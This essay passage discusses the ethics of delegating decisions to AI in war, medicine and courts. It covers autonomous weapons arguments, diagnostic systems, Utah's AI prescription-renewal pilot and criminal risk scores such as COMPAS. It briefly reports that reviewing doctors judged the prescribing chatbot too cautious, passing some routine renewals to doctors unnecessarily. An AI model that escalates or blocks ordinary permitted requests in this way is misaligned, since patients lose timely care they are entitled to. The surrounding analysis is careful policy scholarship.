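Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a reason that doesn't depend on custom. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill one another, as long as they follow the rules. They explain this as a kind of contract. By enlisting, each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, and in return gains permission to attack them. Their argument can be put like this:

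1. An enemy may attack a soldier only because the soldier has given up to him the right not to be attacked.
2. People can give up that right only to someone who is capable of having duties in return.
3. Having such duties takes an understanding of the value of human life, which comes from caring about one's own life and knowing that it will end.
4. A machine has no such understanding, so no soldier can give up the right to a machine.
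5. An officer can't pass her own permission on to the machine.
6. So an autonomous weapon wrongs every soldier it attacks.

They support the fifth premise with everyday cases. A client who shows her accountant her financial records hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm. An executive can't let his seven-year-old daughter take over a negotiation. A missile officer, by contrast, makes the targeting decision herself and can feel how serious it is.

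If this is correct, perfect accuracy would not help, because a machine has no legitimate targets to find. Badly motivated soldiers are also less of a problem for this argument, because it requires only the *capacity* to act for moral reasons. A soldier who acts from spite but could have acted for a good reason is still permitted to fight.

The argument assumes that even soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have some permission to kill, which many philosophers deny. Skerker and colleagues say they don't expect to convert these critics and mainly want to explain why people find killing by machine grotesque. One of the three admits to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist.

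The contract is also imaginary, so what matters is what soldiers would have good reason to accept. If a recruit could choose between facing frightened teenagers, who might not notice his white flag, and a machine that always would, he might well choose the machine. Skerker and colleagues would say that he can't give up his rights to a machine. But he could give them up to the enemy officer and let her use any weapon that follows the rules, just as the client doesn't complain if her accountant runs her figures through a program.

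Skerker and colleagues consider a similar reply, framed as a dilemma. If the weapon is simple, it is only a tool and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to apply the laws of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can give up their rights to it after all. They accept the point about simple weapons but think there is a middle case. A machine that doesn't understand why the rules matter could still follow them at least as well as a soldier does, by avoiding empirical and practical mistakes. It would then be choosing targets without being a moral agent.

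In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard rejects a middle case. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks such a weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people gave it in advance. This is hard to believe of a weapon that learns, since its designers may be unable to predict what it will do. But even if Skerker and colleagues are right that machines can choose without understanding, they still have to show that the machine's choice cancels the officer's. If she sends it to attack a column of tanks and it picks the third tank, it is natural to say that she attacked the column.

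The arguments from reasons, respect and rights all face this difficulty. They work only if the machine is enough of an agent to come between the officer and the person killed, but not enough of one to have reasons, show respect or hold permissions itself.

### Whether the same arguments condemn driverless cars

Dombrovszki thinks philosophers are biased. They treat the responsibility gap as a reason to ban autonomous weapons but as a puzzle to solve for driverless cars. Yet a driverless car can also kill someone without anyone clearly being to blame, and it doesn't act for the right reasons either.

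Purves and colleagues anticipated this charge, answering that cars exist to carry people, not to kill them, and that cars rarely make life-and-death decisions, whereas weapons make them all the time. Dombrovszki replies that killing enemy soldiers is legitimate, so only accidental civilian deaths should count, and a good weapon might not cause many more of those than cars do. He adds that the weapon's purpose in a just war is to protect people.

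His first reply assumes that it is legitimate for a *machine* to kill soldiers, which his opponents deny. But he is right that the arguments about the responsibility gap and about rules apply to cars as much as to weapons, so nobody who dismisses them for cars should use them against weapons.

The other objections distinguish autonomous weapons from driverless cars better. When a car leaves a cyclist a little less room, it puts her at risk but doesn't select her to be killed. The contract between soldiers has no counterpart on the road, because nobody gives up the right to life by crossing the street. The argument from reasons distinguishes the two less clearly. Purves and colleagues say they wouldn't be very troubled if it ruled out driverless cars too. They should be, given how many fewer crashes the cars have. If the objection can be outweighed, as they say, road safety may well outweigh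 it.

### A machine with moral understanding

Suppose engineers one day build a weapon that really understands why killing matters. It could act for the right reasons and acknowledge the humanity of its targets. Soldiers could give up their right not to be killed by it, as they do with one another. People might still feel insulted at being hunted by a machine, but the other objections based on reasons, respect and rights would no longer apply.

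It would be hard to tell whether anyone had built a machine that understood why some killings are wrong. A language model can already explain why it is wrong to shoot a prisoner, but a good explanation doesn't prove that the model cares about prisoners. A perfect weapon would behave the same way with or without understanding, so its record in battle would not show whether it understood.

The Gradient's essay proposes a machine that lacks full understanding but could still deserve blame. It would have "machine guilt", an internal state that registers when it has done wrong and how seriously, and then changes its future behaviour. The essay supposes that the machine would feel no pain. Such a machine might close the responsibility gap, but it wouldn't satisfy Skerker and colleagues, who think a machine has to value its own life before it can understand the value of ours.

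A machine that did value its life would raise a new problem. Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that its life would then have moral value too, so sending it to die in place of a human soldier would gain nothing morally. Its makers would also have created someone in order to send them to war. Objections to how we treated the machine would therefore grow stronger as it more fully avoided the objections about its victims.

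Other objections get stronger as weapons improve, whether or not the weapons understand anything. Simpson and Müller mention several that their defence doesn't cover. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. It needs less support from its people, because it doesn't have to persuade them to fight. It also doesn't have to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fight in an unjust war.

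Perfect obedience to the laws of war would not prevent any of this. Those laws mostly govern how armies fight, not whether they should fight, and they apply equally to both sides. A country that invaded its neighbour with perfect weapons could kill the defending soldiers without striking an unlawful target.

Dombrovszki replies that every military advance makes war more tempting for the side that has it, and that nobody would stop developing all new weapons for that reason. He is right that other weapons also make war easier to wage. But cannons and battleships still needed crews, and crews sometimes refused orders. A legislature could require its own approval before each use of an autonomous army, which would meet part of the objection. But it would have to rely on the government to respect the vote, because there would be no soldiers to disobey an unlawful order to attack.

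## Medicine: diagnosis, prescribing and deciding for patients

A medical decision is supposed to serve the patient, who has usually asked for help, whereas a weapon acts against the person it selects. Doctors often make three different decisions for a patient in one appointment, and the objections to delegating each one differ.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman sees her doctor because her heart sometimes flutters. The doctor uses a heart tracing to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The next step is to choose a treatment, perhaps a blood thinner at a dose that suits her kidneys. Somebody also has to decide whether a lower risk of stroke is worth a higher risk of serious bleeding. She may dread a stroke most because she nursed her husband after one, or she may care more about doing woodwork without worrying over every cut. Unlike the diagnosis, this decision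 depends almost entirely on what she wants.

### Diagnosis

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph the back of a diabetic patient's eyes, and the software checks the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to return in 12 months. The clinic has therefore delegated the referral decision to the software.

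In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They compared the usable results, from 819 people, with expert readings of more detailed images.

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software said to see a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Software said to come back in a year | 25 | 556 |

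IDx-DR caught 87% of the people who had the disease and cleared 90% of those who didn't, which met the targets set before the trial. It missed about one case in eight, but the FDA estimated that about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, and for them the alternative was often no test. The manufacturer accepted liability for the software's mistakes, which removed an institutional objection. An in-principle objection is hard to find, since few people care who looks at a photograph of their retina as long as the answer is right.

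IDx-DR looks for one disease. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company presented in *Science* and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), tries to work out which of thousands of diseases a patient has. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes how it was tested. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few lines about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price. A separate AI model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. At the end, the doctor or system names a disease, and a marker compares it with the published diagnosis. MAI-DxO works as a panel of AI agents that suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and track the cost.

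The 2026 study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO got 83% right, while generalist physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a South Korean news report. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, had announced that an earlier version scored up to 85% on the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. The gap in the 2026 study was smaller but still very large when physicians could use reference materials, with MAI-DxO scoring about 2.3 times their rate.

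The comparison left out specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the underlying language models produced much of the improvement and that Microsoft's panel amplified it. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from an ordinary chatbot.

Simulated cases also leave out some of the hardest work. If MAI-DxO asks whether the patient has a rash, the file can supply the answer because a doctor once noticed a faint mark on her skin and recognized that it mattered. A real patient may forget a symptom, lie about drinking or go home before the blood test. The journal also picks cases because they are unusual, and all of them have a known diagnosis. A system that does well on them might order expensive tests for ordinary headaches, although the emergency results make this less likely. A correct diagnosis also helps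 only if it changes what happens to the patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare.

Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients. The emergency cases came from the same hospital's records, so success there would not show how well the system works elsewhere.

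All these objections are about errors or verification, and good trials could answer them. The best old objection to formulas was that they miss a rare but decisive fact, such as a broken leg. That objection is now much weaker, because a language model can take account of any fact someone gives it. The worry that doctors will lose their own skill is different, because it grows as the systems improve.

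### Prescribing

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own rules for companies that test AI under state supervision. The terms are in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though its title still says "Draft".

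A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription. The patient then says whether the drug is working and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the system finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human doctor.

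The agreement moves from advice to delegation in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They raised an objection about errors, that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and an institutional one, that they had learned of the programme only after it was live. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, illustrated the first objection with a patient on a blood thinner who may have developed a stomach ulcer since her last prescription, which makes the drug dangerous. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot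 in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state later set up a working group with the board.

The board was comparing the chatbot with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill. Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If most refills in Utah happen that way, the chatbot's questions might reveal an ulcer that a busy doctor would have missed. A survey of Utah's clinics could settle the part of this dispute that is about how doctors handle refills.

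Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Converted to 100 requests, they look roughly like this:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 4 |
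| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed with the AI | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

Like MYCIN's scores in the 1970s, these figures measure agreement with experts. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, says that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, a doctor reading its notes might not notice the omission. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records,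 and the slides list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a small pilot can prove little about safety. By the rule of three, which RAND applied to driverless cars, if 250 patients come through without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If 1,250 do, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Harm is also harder to spot than a car crash, since a patient who bleeds two months later may never connect the bleeding with the chatbot.

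Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more requests, because doctors found it too cautious. That would spare some patients a delay, but it would also approve some renewals that a doctor would have stopped. Deciding how many of those renewals to accept in exchange for fewer delays is a value judgement, as is deciding how much room a driverless car should leave a cyclist.

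Patients harmed by the system can still sue Doctronic, which says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the company must cover claims against the state offices that run the pilot. But the state has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorized, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription can therefore carry the name of someone who did not make the decision and is not accountable to the licensing authorities for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company takes over the doctor's usual responsibility. These problems are institutional, and a legislature could solve them by making the company legally responsible for the prescription, as Britain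 did for self-driving cars.

Most of the pilot's medical critics do not object to AI prescribing in principle. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants the AI to meet standards like those for doctors, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributes the resistance mainly to economic fears. Some doctors may well fear for their incomes, but their concerns about ulcers could still be valid.

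In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Unlike a renewal, a first prescription doesn't continue a plan that a patient and her doctor have already agreed on. One acne treatment might work faster and another might irritate the skin less, so the right choice depends partly on what the patient cares about.

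### Explanations, empathy and uniqueness

Critics of medical AI have long complained that it can't explain its decisions. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) replied in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that much of accepted medicine can't be explained either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. Doctors use these drugs because experience and trials show that they work.

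Good explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave the drug flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because extra heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death and the drug suppresses them. But a large trial found that patients who took the drug were more likely to die. London would rather rely on tested accuracy than on a convincing explanation.

But the test has to measure the right thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients intensively. A hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home would have sent away some of the patients at highest risk. Researchers spotted the problem because they could read the rules the system had learned. A trial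 that followed patients would also have revealed it, though possibly after some of them had died. Explanations therefore matter most before good trials exist, which makes this a verification objection.

Patients also need explanations so that they can decide about treatment. The woman with atrial fibrillation doesn't need to know how the software read her heart tracing, but she can't decide whether to take a blood thinner without knowing how it would change her chances of a stroke and of a serious bleed. London's reply doesn't remove that need, but a machine can meet it by giving her the figures.

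Another old objection is that AI lacks empathy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft et al., 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of written replies. Thirteen found the AI's replies more empathetic than the professionals', and the pooled difference was about two points on a ten-point scale. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), actors playing patients typed messages to a doctor or to Google's AMIE system without knowing which. Over 159 scenarios, the actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 measures. Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked health professionals to rate replies from a chatbot and from doctors to 195 questions from an online forum. The raters judged 45% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'.

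The doctors had some disadvantages. Those on the forum were volunteers, and the chatbot wrote about four times as much. They also had to reply in writing, so they couldn't use their voice, facial expressions or touch to comfort patients. Still, the chatbot's replies refute the claim that machines can't produce kind words.

Someone might object instead that no one behind the words cares. Blinded studies can't test this objection because they hide from patients whether a person wrote the reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies and told some of them that a person had written the replies. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed this. The wording is only part of what the reader values, as with a condolence letter. The objection would still hold if the wording were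 perfect, but it is about who should listen to a patient and break bad news to her, and a doctor can do both after a machine has made the diagnosis.

The third complaint is that AI overlooks what is special about each patient. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered business students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor was to carry it out, and 26% when a computer was. Both groups were told that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. The researchers traced the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine treats everybody the same way. The reluctance was stronger among people who saw themselves as unusual, and it disappeared when the researchers described the AI as tailoring care to each patient or when a doctor kept the final decision.

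The result for tailored care suggests that many people were worried about accuracy in their own case. They had heard that the computer was right as often as the doctor, but seem to have thought that this applied to other people. Meehl's critics made the same mistake when they said that the studies of clinicians didn't apply to them. The other result is harder to interpret, because a patient might want a doctor to have the last word for either of two reasons. She might think a doctor would notice what is unusual about her, which a perfect machine would also do, or she might want a person to answer for the decision, which even a perfect machine couldn't provide.

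### Whose values rank the treatments

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected to systems that rank treatments for a patient. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments to maximize how long patients live. Some patients would rather have a shorter life with less illness. McDougall argued that ranking treatments without considering this preference imposes values on patients, much as paternalistic doctors used to.

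Suppose treatment A would give a patient 24 months to live, 12 of them seriously ill. Treatment B would give her 18 months, 2 of them seriously ill. Let w be the value she puts on a month of serious illness, compared with 1 for a month in reasonable health. Then

A = 12 + 12w

B = 16 + 2w

A is better for her only if 10w is more than 4, so w has to be above 0.4. Ranking by survival counts every month equally, which sets w at 1. Even if the forecasts of 24 and 18 months were exactly right, the ranking would be wrong for anyone whose w is 0.3.

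The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall confuses advice with decisions, since the patient remains free to pick the second treatment on the list. He is right that the patient is formally free, but in practice a tired patient may take the first treatment listed, just as banks usually followed a bad SCHUFA score. Human doctors also rank treatments by their own values, often without noticing, and the numbers a program uses to rank them are at least easier to find and change.

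McDougall proposed building systems that ask for the patient's values and rank treatments accordingly, and her objection doesn't apply to systems that do this. The remaining objection is to anyone but the patient choosing the values used to rank treatments, and it applies equally to a machine, an oncologist and a well-meaning son.

Asking a patient what she values may not be enough, since she may discover this only while making the decision. A system could instead estimate her values from the choices of similar patients, but even if it got them right, she would have lost the chance to work them out herself.

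### Speaking for patients who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, hospitals usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but some patients have no relative to ask. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other proxies predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time.

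Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested an AI proxy in Singapore. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 each trained an agent, built on the language model GPT-4o, to make decisions for them. They then said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped in each of five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives who disagreed. Participants and their agents agreed 86.7% of the time, or on 65 of 75 decisions if everyone answered all five.

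This figure isn't comparable with the much lower 68%, because the participants had only just told the agents what they valued, while a daughter may be relying on a conversation from ten years ago. Some of the answers may also have been easy to guess. Most people probably want resuscitation during a treatable infection, and many don't want it when they have weeks to live. To show that the agents had captured individual preferences, researchers would have to compare them with a simple rule that gave everyone the same answers. The study was small and designed to explore what people want from such agents, so it is weak evidence of their accuracy.

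The participants' ideas were mostly cautious. Some imagined using the agent to think through their wishes, or as an advocate for those wishes in a family dispute. Others would let it act as a proxy if a human approved its decisions. Six of the 15 could not name a person they would trust as their proxy, so their alternative to a machine might be a public guardian who had never met them.

Even if a later system could predict every patient's choice perfectly, a surgeon who learned from it that a conscious patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask her. The surgeon has no permission to operate until she gives her consent. In the same way, a registrar who knew that two people would say "I do" could not marry them in their absence. There is therefore an in-principle objection to replacing a competent patient's choice with a prediction, though other reasons might outweigh it, for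 example if she would die in the time it took to ask.

An unconscious patient can't consent, so the only alternative to an AI's prediction of what she would want is another person's guess. If she has no family and left no instructions, it is hard to see why a hospital should prefer a stranger's guess to a perfect prediction.

Even then, there may be no single fact about what she would choose. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. When the odds were given as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same odds were given as chances of dying. A perfect predictor might predict that a patient would accept surgery if a doctor described it one way and refuse it if he described it another way, and someone would still have to decide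 which of those choices to follow.

A patient's wishes can also change over time. A man might write at 60 that he would never want treatment to prolong his life if he had dementia, then at 80 have dementia and spend contented days in the garden. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the earlier wishes should govern, while the lawyer Rebecca Dresser gave priority to the patient's current interests. Even an AI system that perfectly predicted what the man would choose at each age would not settle which choice his doctors should follow.

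If a mother has formally appointed her daughter as her proxy, the daughter may speak for her even if a neighbour would guess her wishes better, because a human proxy's authority doesn't come from being accurate. The law could let people appoint an AI system in the same way, and its authority would then come from the patient's actual choice. That would meet the objection that a prediction is no substitute for consent, at least for patients who had appointed an AI system.

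Many people might not want their own stated preferences to determine their care once they can no longer decide. Puchalski and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions for them*, asked two groups of American hospital patients what should happen in that situation. In the two groups, 71% and 78% wanted their family and doctor to make the decision rather than follow the patient's stated preferences. A perfect predictor of what those patients wanted would therefore predict that they wanted their family and doctor to decide.

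## Judging: risk scores, AI arbitrators and the right to a human judge

Unlike patients, who can usually refuse a treatment, defendants can't refuse a prison sentence. Courts decide about people who never asked them to and may never accept the result, so a judge needs the authority to decide as well as accuracy, and many people think she also has to listen. Weizenbaum thought computers should never be judges, even if some of their rulings were correct. Courts have nonetheless used software to assess defendants for years, and some arbitrators now let it draft their rulings.

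### Risk scores in criminal courts

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk, and the judge cited this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

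Loomis appealed. The company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check whether it had scored him correctly. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the program took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), noting that the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required reports containing scores to warn judges about the program's weaknesses, including studies suggesting that it rates minority offenders as high risk too often.

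The secrecy is an institutional problem, since a legislature could make companies disclose their formulas. Courts might not need secret formulas at all. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while groups of strangers recruited online were right 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well, which is consistent with Dawes's work on simple formulas. A defendant can check those two facts about himself far more easily than a secret score.

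The court's compromise is hard to apply because a judge who has seen the words "high risk" can't easily know what sentence she would have passed without them. Wisconsin could measure the scores' effect by withholding them in a random sample of cases and comparing the sentences. If the sentences differed much, the scores would be affecting how long people spend in prison, which the court said they must not do.

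Forecasting systems are better suited to bail than to sentencing. A sentence is supposed to reflect what someone did, which no forecast measures. When setting bail, New York's judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a system on several hundred thousand of the city's cases. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates, while also reducing racial disparities.

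Nobody knows whether the people whom judges jailed would have returned to court, and lenders and parole boards lack the same kind of evidence about the people they turn down. The researchers could partly overcome this because some judges are more lenient than others and the court assigned cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can let the system choose 10 of them to jail. If the remaining 80 miss fewer court dates than the strict judge's 80, the system has chosen better than the strict judge. The headline figures also depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved.

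They also assume that judges would follow the system. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that this led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. A better formula has little effect if judges, like Meehl's clinicians, can ignore it.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

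The best-known objection to COMPAS is that it treats Black defendants unfairly. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that developed COMPAS replied that its scores were fair because a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

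Both sides had their figures broadly right, and a little algebra explains how. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who won't reoffend whom the system wrongly flags as high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that

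FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people in a group of N. The system correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders, and for each of them it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the formula.

Suppose a system predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A reoffends, but only 30% of group B does. In both groups, 70% of the people flagged as likely to reoffend do so (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.7), and the system fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend (a false negative rate, or FNR, of 0.3).

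| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the system flags | 350 | 210 |
| Other people whom it flags | 150 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom it flags (FPR) | 30% | 13% |

A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, as the company wanted. But a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint. The system could equalize the false positive rates by flagging another 120 harmless people in group B. That would help nobody in group A, and a flag in group B would then be right only half the time.

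This objection is in-practice, though it looks like one of principle. The two kinds of fairness conflict only because the system makes mistakes, and someone has to decide who bears them. If the system never erred, PPV would be 1 and FNR would be 0, so the formula would give a false positive rate of zero for both groups, whatever their values of p.

It weakens unevenly as the system improves, though. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the system would wrongly flag 25 people in group A and 15 in group B, instead of 150 and 90. The false positive rates would be 5% and about 2.1%, so a harmless person in group A would still be 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Someone who cares how many people the system wrongs should be pleased with the progress, but someone who cares only about the ratio would see none until the system was perfect.

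Perhaps no system could be perfect, because whether someone reoffends depends partly on luck. The conflict would then be permanent, but it would still be about errors. It would also apply to human judges, since the formula doesn't depend on who makes the predictions. Replacing COMPAS with a person would only make the unequal rates harder to measure.

A "perfect" system also has to do more than predict the data. Courts usually learn that someone has reoffended because the police arrested him. If officers arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a system that predicted every arrest correctly would reproduce that unfairness exactly. Making a system better at predicting arrests wouldn't correct this, because predicting arrests is the wrong aim.

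### Language models as judges

Risk scores cover only one narrow question, but researchers have since tested language models on whole cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which Spamann and Klöhn had used in an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with an earlier ruling. The portrayal had a large effect on the judges, while the earlier ruling had no detectable effect. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, as it had been of law students who took the same test. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, with little success.

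Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5, a newer model, gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges had done so about half the time.

According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the first result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they are wise. Which is true depends on what the court is deciding. A likeable defendant shouldn't be more likely to win an argument about what a statute means. But when a judge chooses a sentence, a defendant's remorse or terrible childhood may properly count, and a model that ignored them would be mistaken.

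Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges instead of replacing them, because human judgement includes something that AI by its nature cannot replicate. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, since it shows only how one model behaved in one case, and a system could learn when sympathy is relevant. More capable models might provide sympathy if it matters because it leads to better sentences, but not if it matters because a person feels it. The experiment has no bearing on the second view because it measured only outcomes.

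In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh imagines a contest in which evaluators compare opinions written by an AI with opinions written by human judges. If the AI's opinions are as persuasive, he thinks we should accept it as a judge, whatever goes on inside it. Moor similarly held that justifications are the evidence of competence where standards are fuzzy. But that evidence can be weak. The judges in the war crimes experiment discussed law and policy in their written reasons and left out the personal details that had swayed their decisions.

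The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh unintentionally supplies a counterexample to Volokh's test in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). The paper describes a machine that picks at random among the interpretations the parties propose, then searches earlier cases for statements that support its pick. If it can build a valid argument, it announces the verdict, and if not, it tries another interpretation. Readers who didn't know about the random choice might find its opinions sound, so it could pass Volokh's test.

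This doesn't trouble MacIntosh, who thinks that many legal questions have several acceptable answers and that "good enough is all that law ever is". Most losing parties would be furious to learn that a coin had decided their case. Yet courts already assign cases to judges at random, so a litigant can lose by chance when her case goes to one judge rather than another who reads the statute differently. Someone who loses to a machine's coin toss can still object that the machine, unlike a judge, didn't believe in its answer. But the machine needn't be less consistent than judges, because it could toss the coin once for each disputed question and follow the result in every later case.

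### Whether the rule of law favours machines

MacIntosh goes further than Volokh and argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible. The rule of law is supposed to mean that people live under impartial principles, not the whims of whoever is in charge. Human judges get tired, have favourites and fail to work out everything their principles imply, and machines need not have these faults. The people who build the machines would have their own biases, but they could take their time and have critics check their work, without the pressure of a real case.

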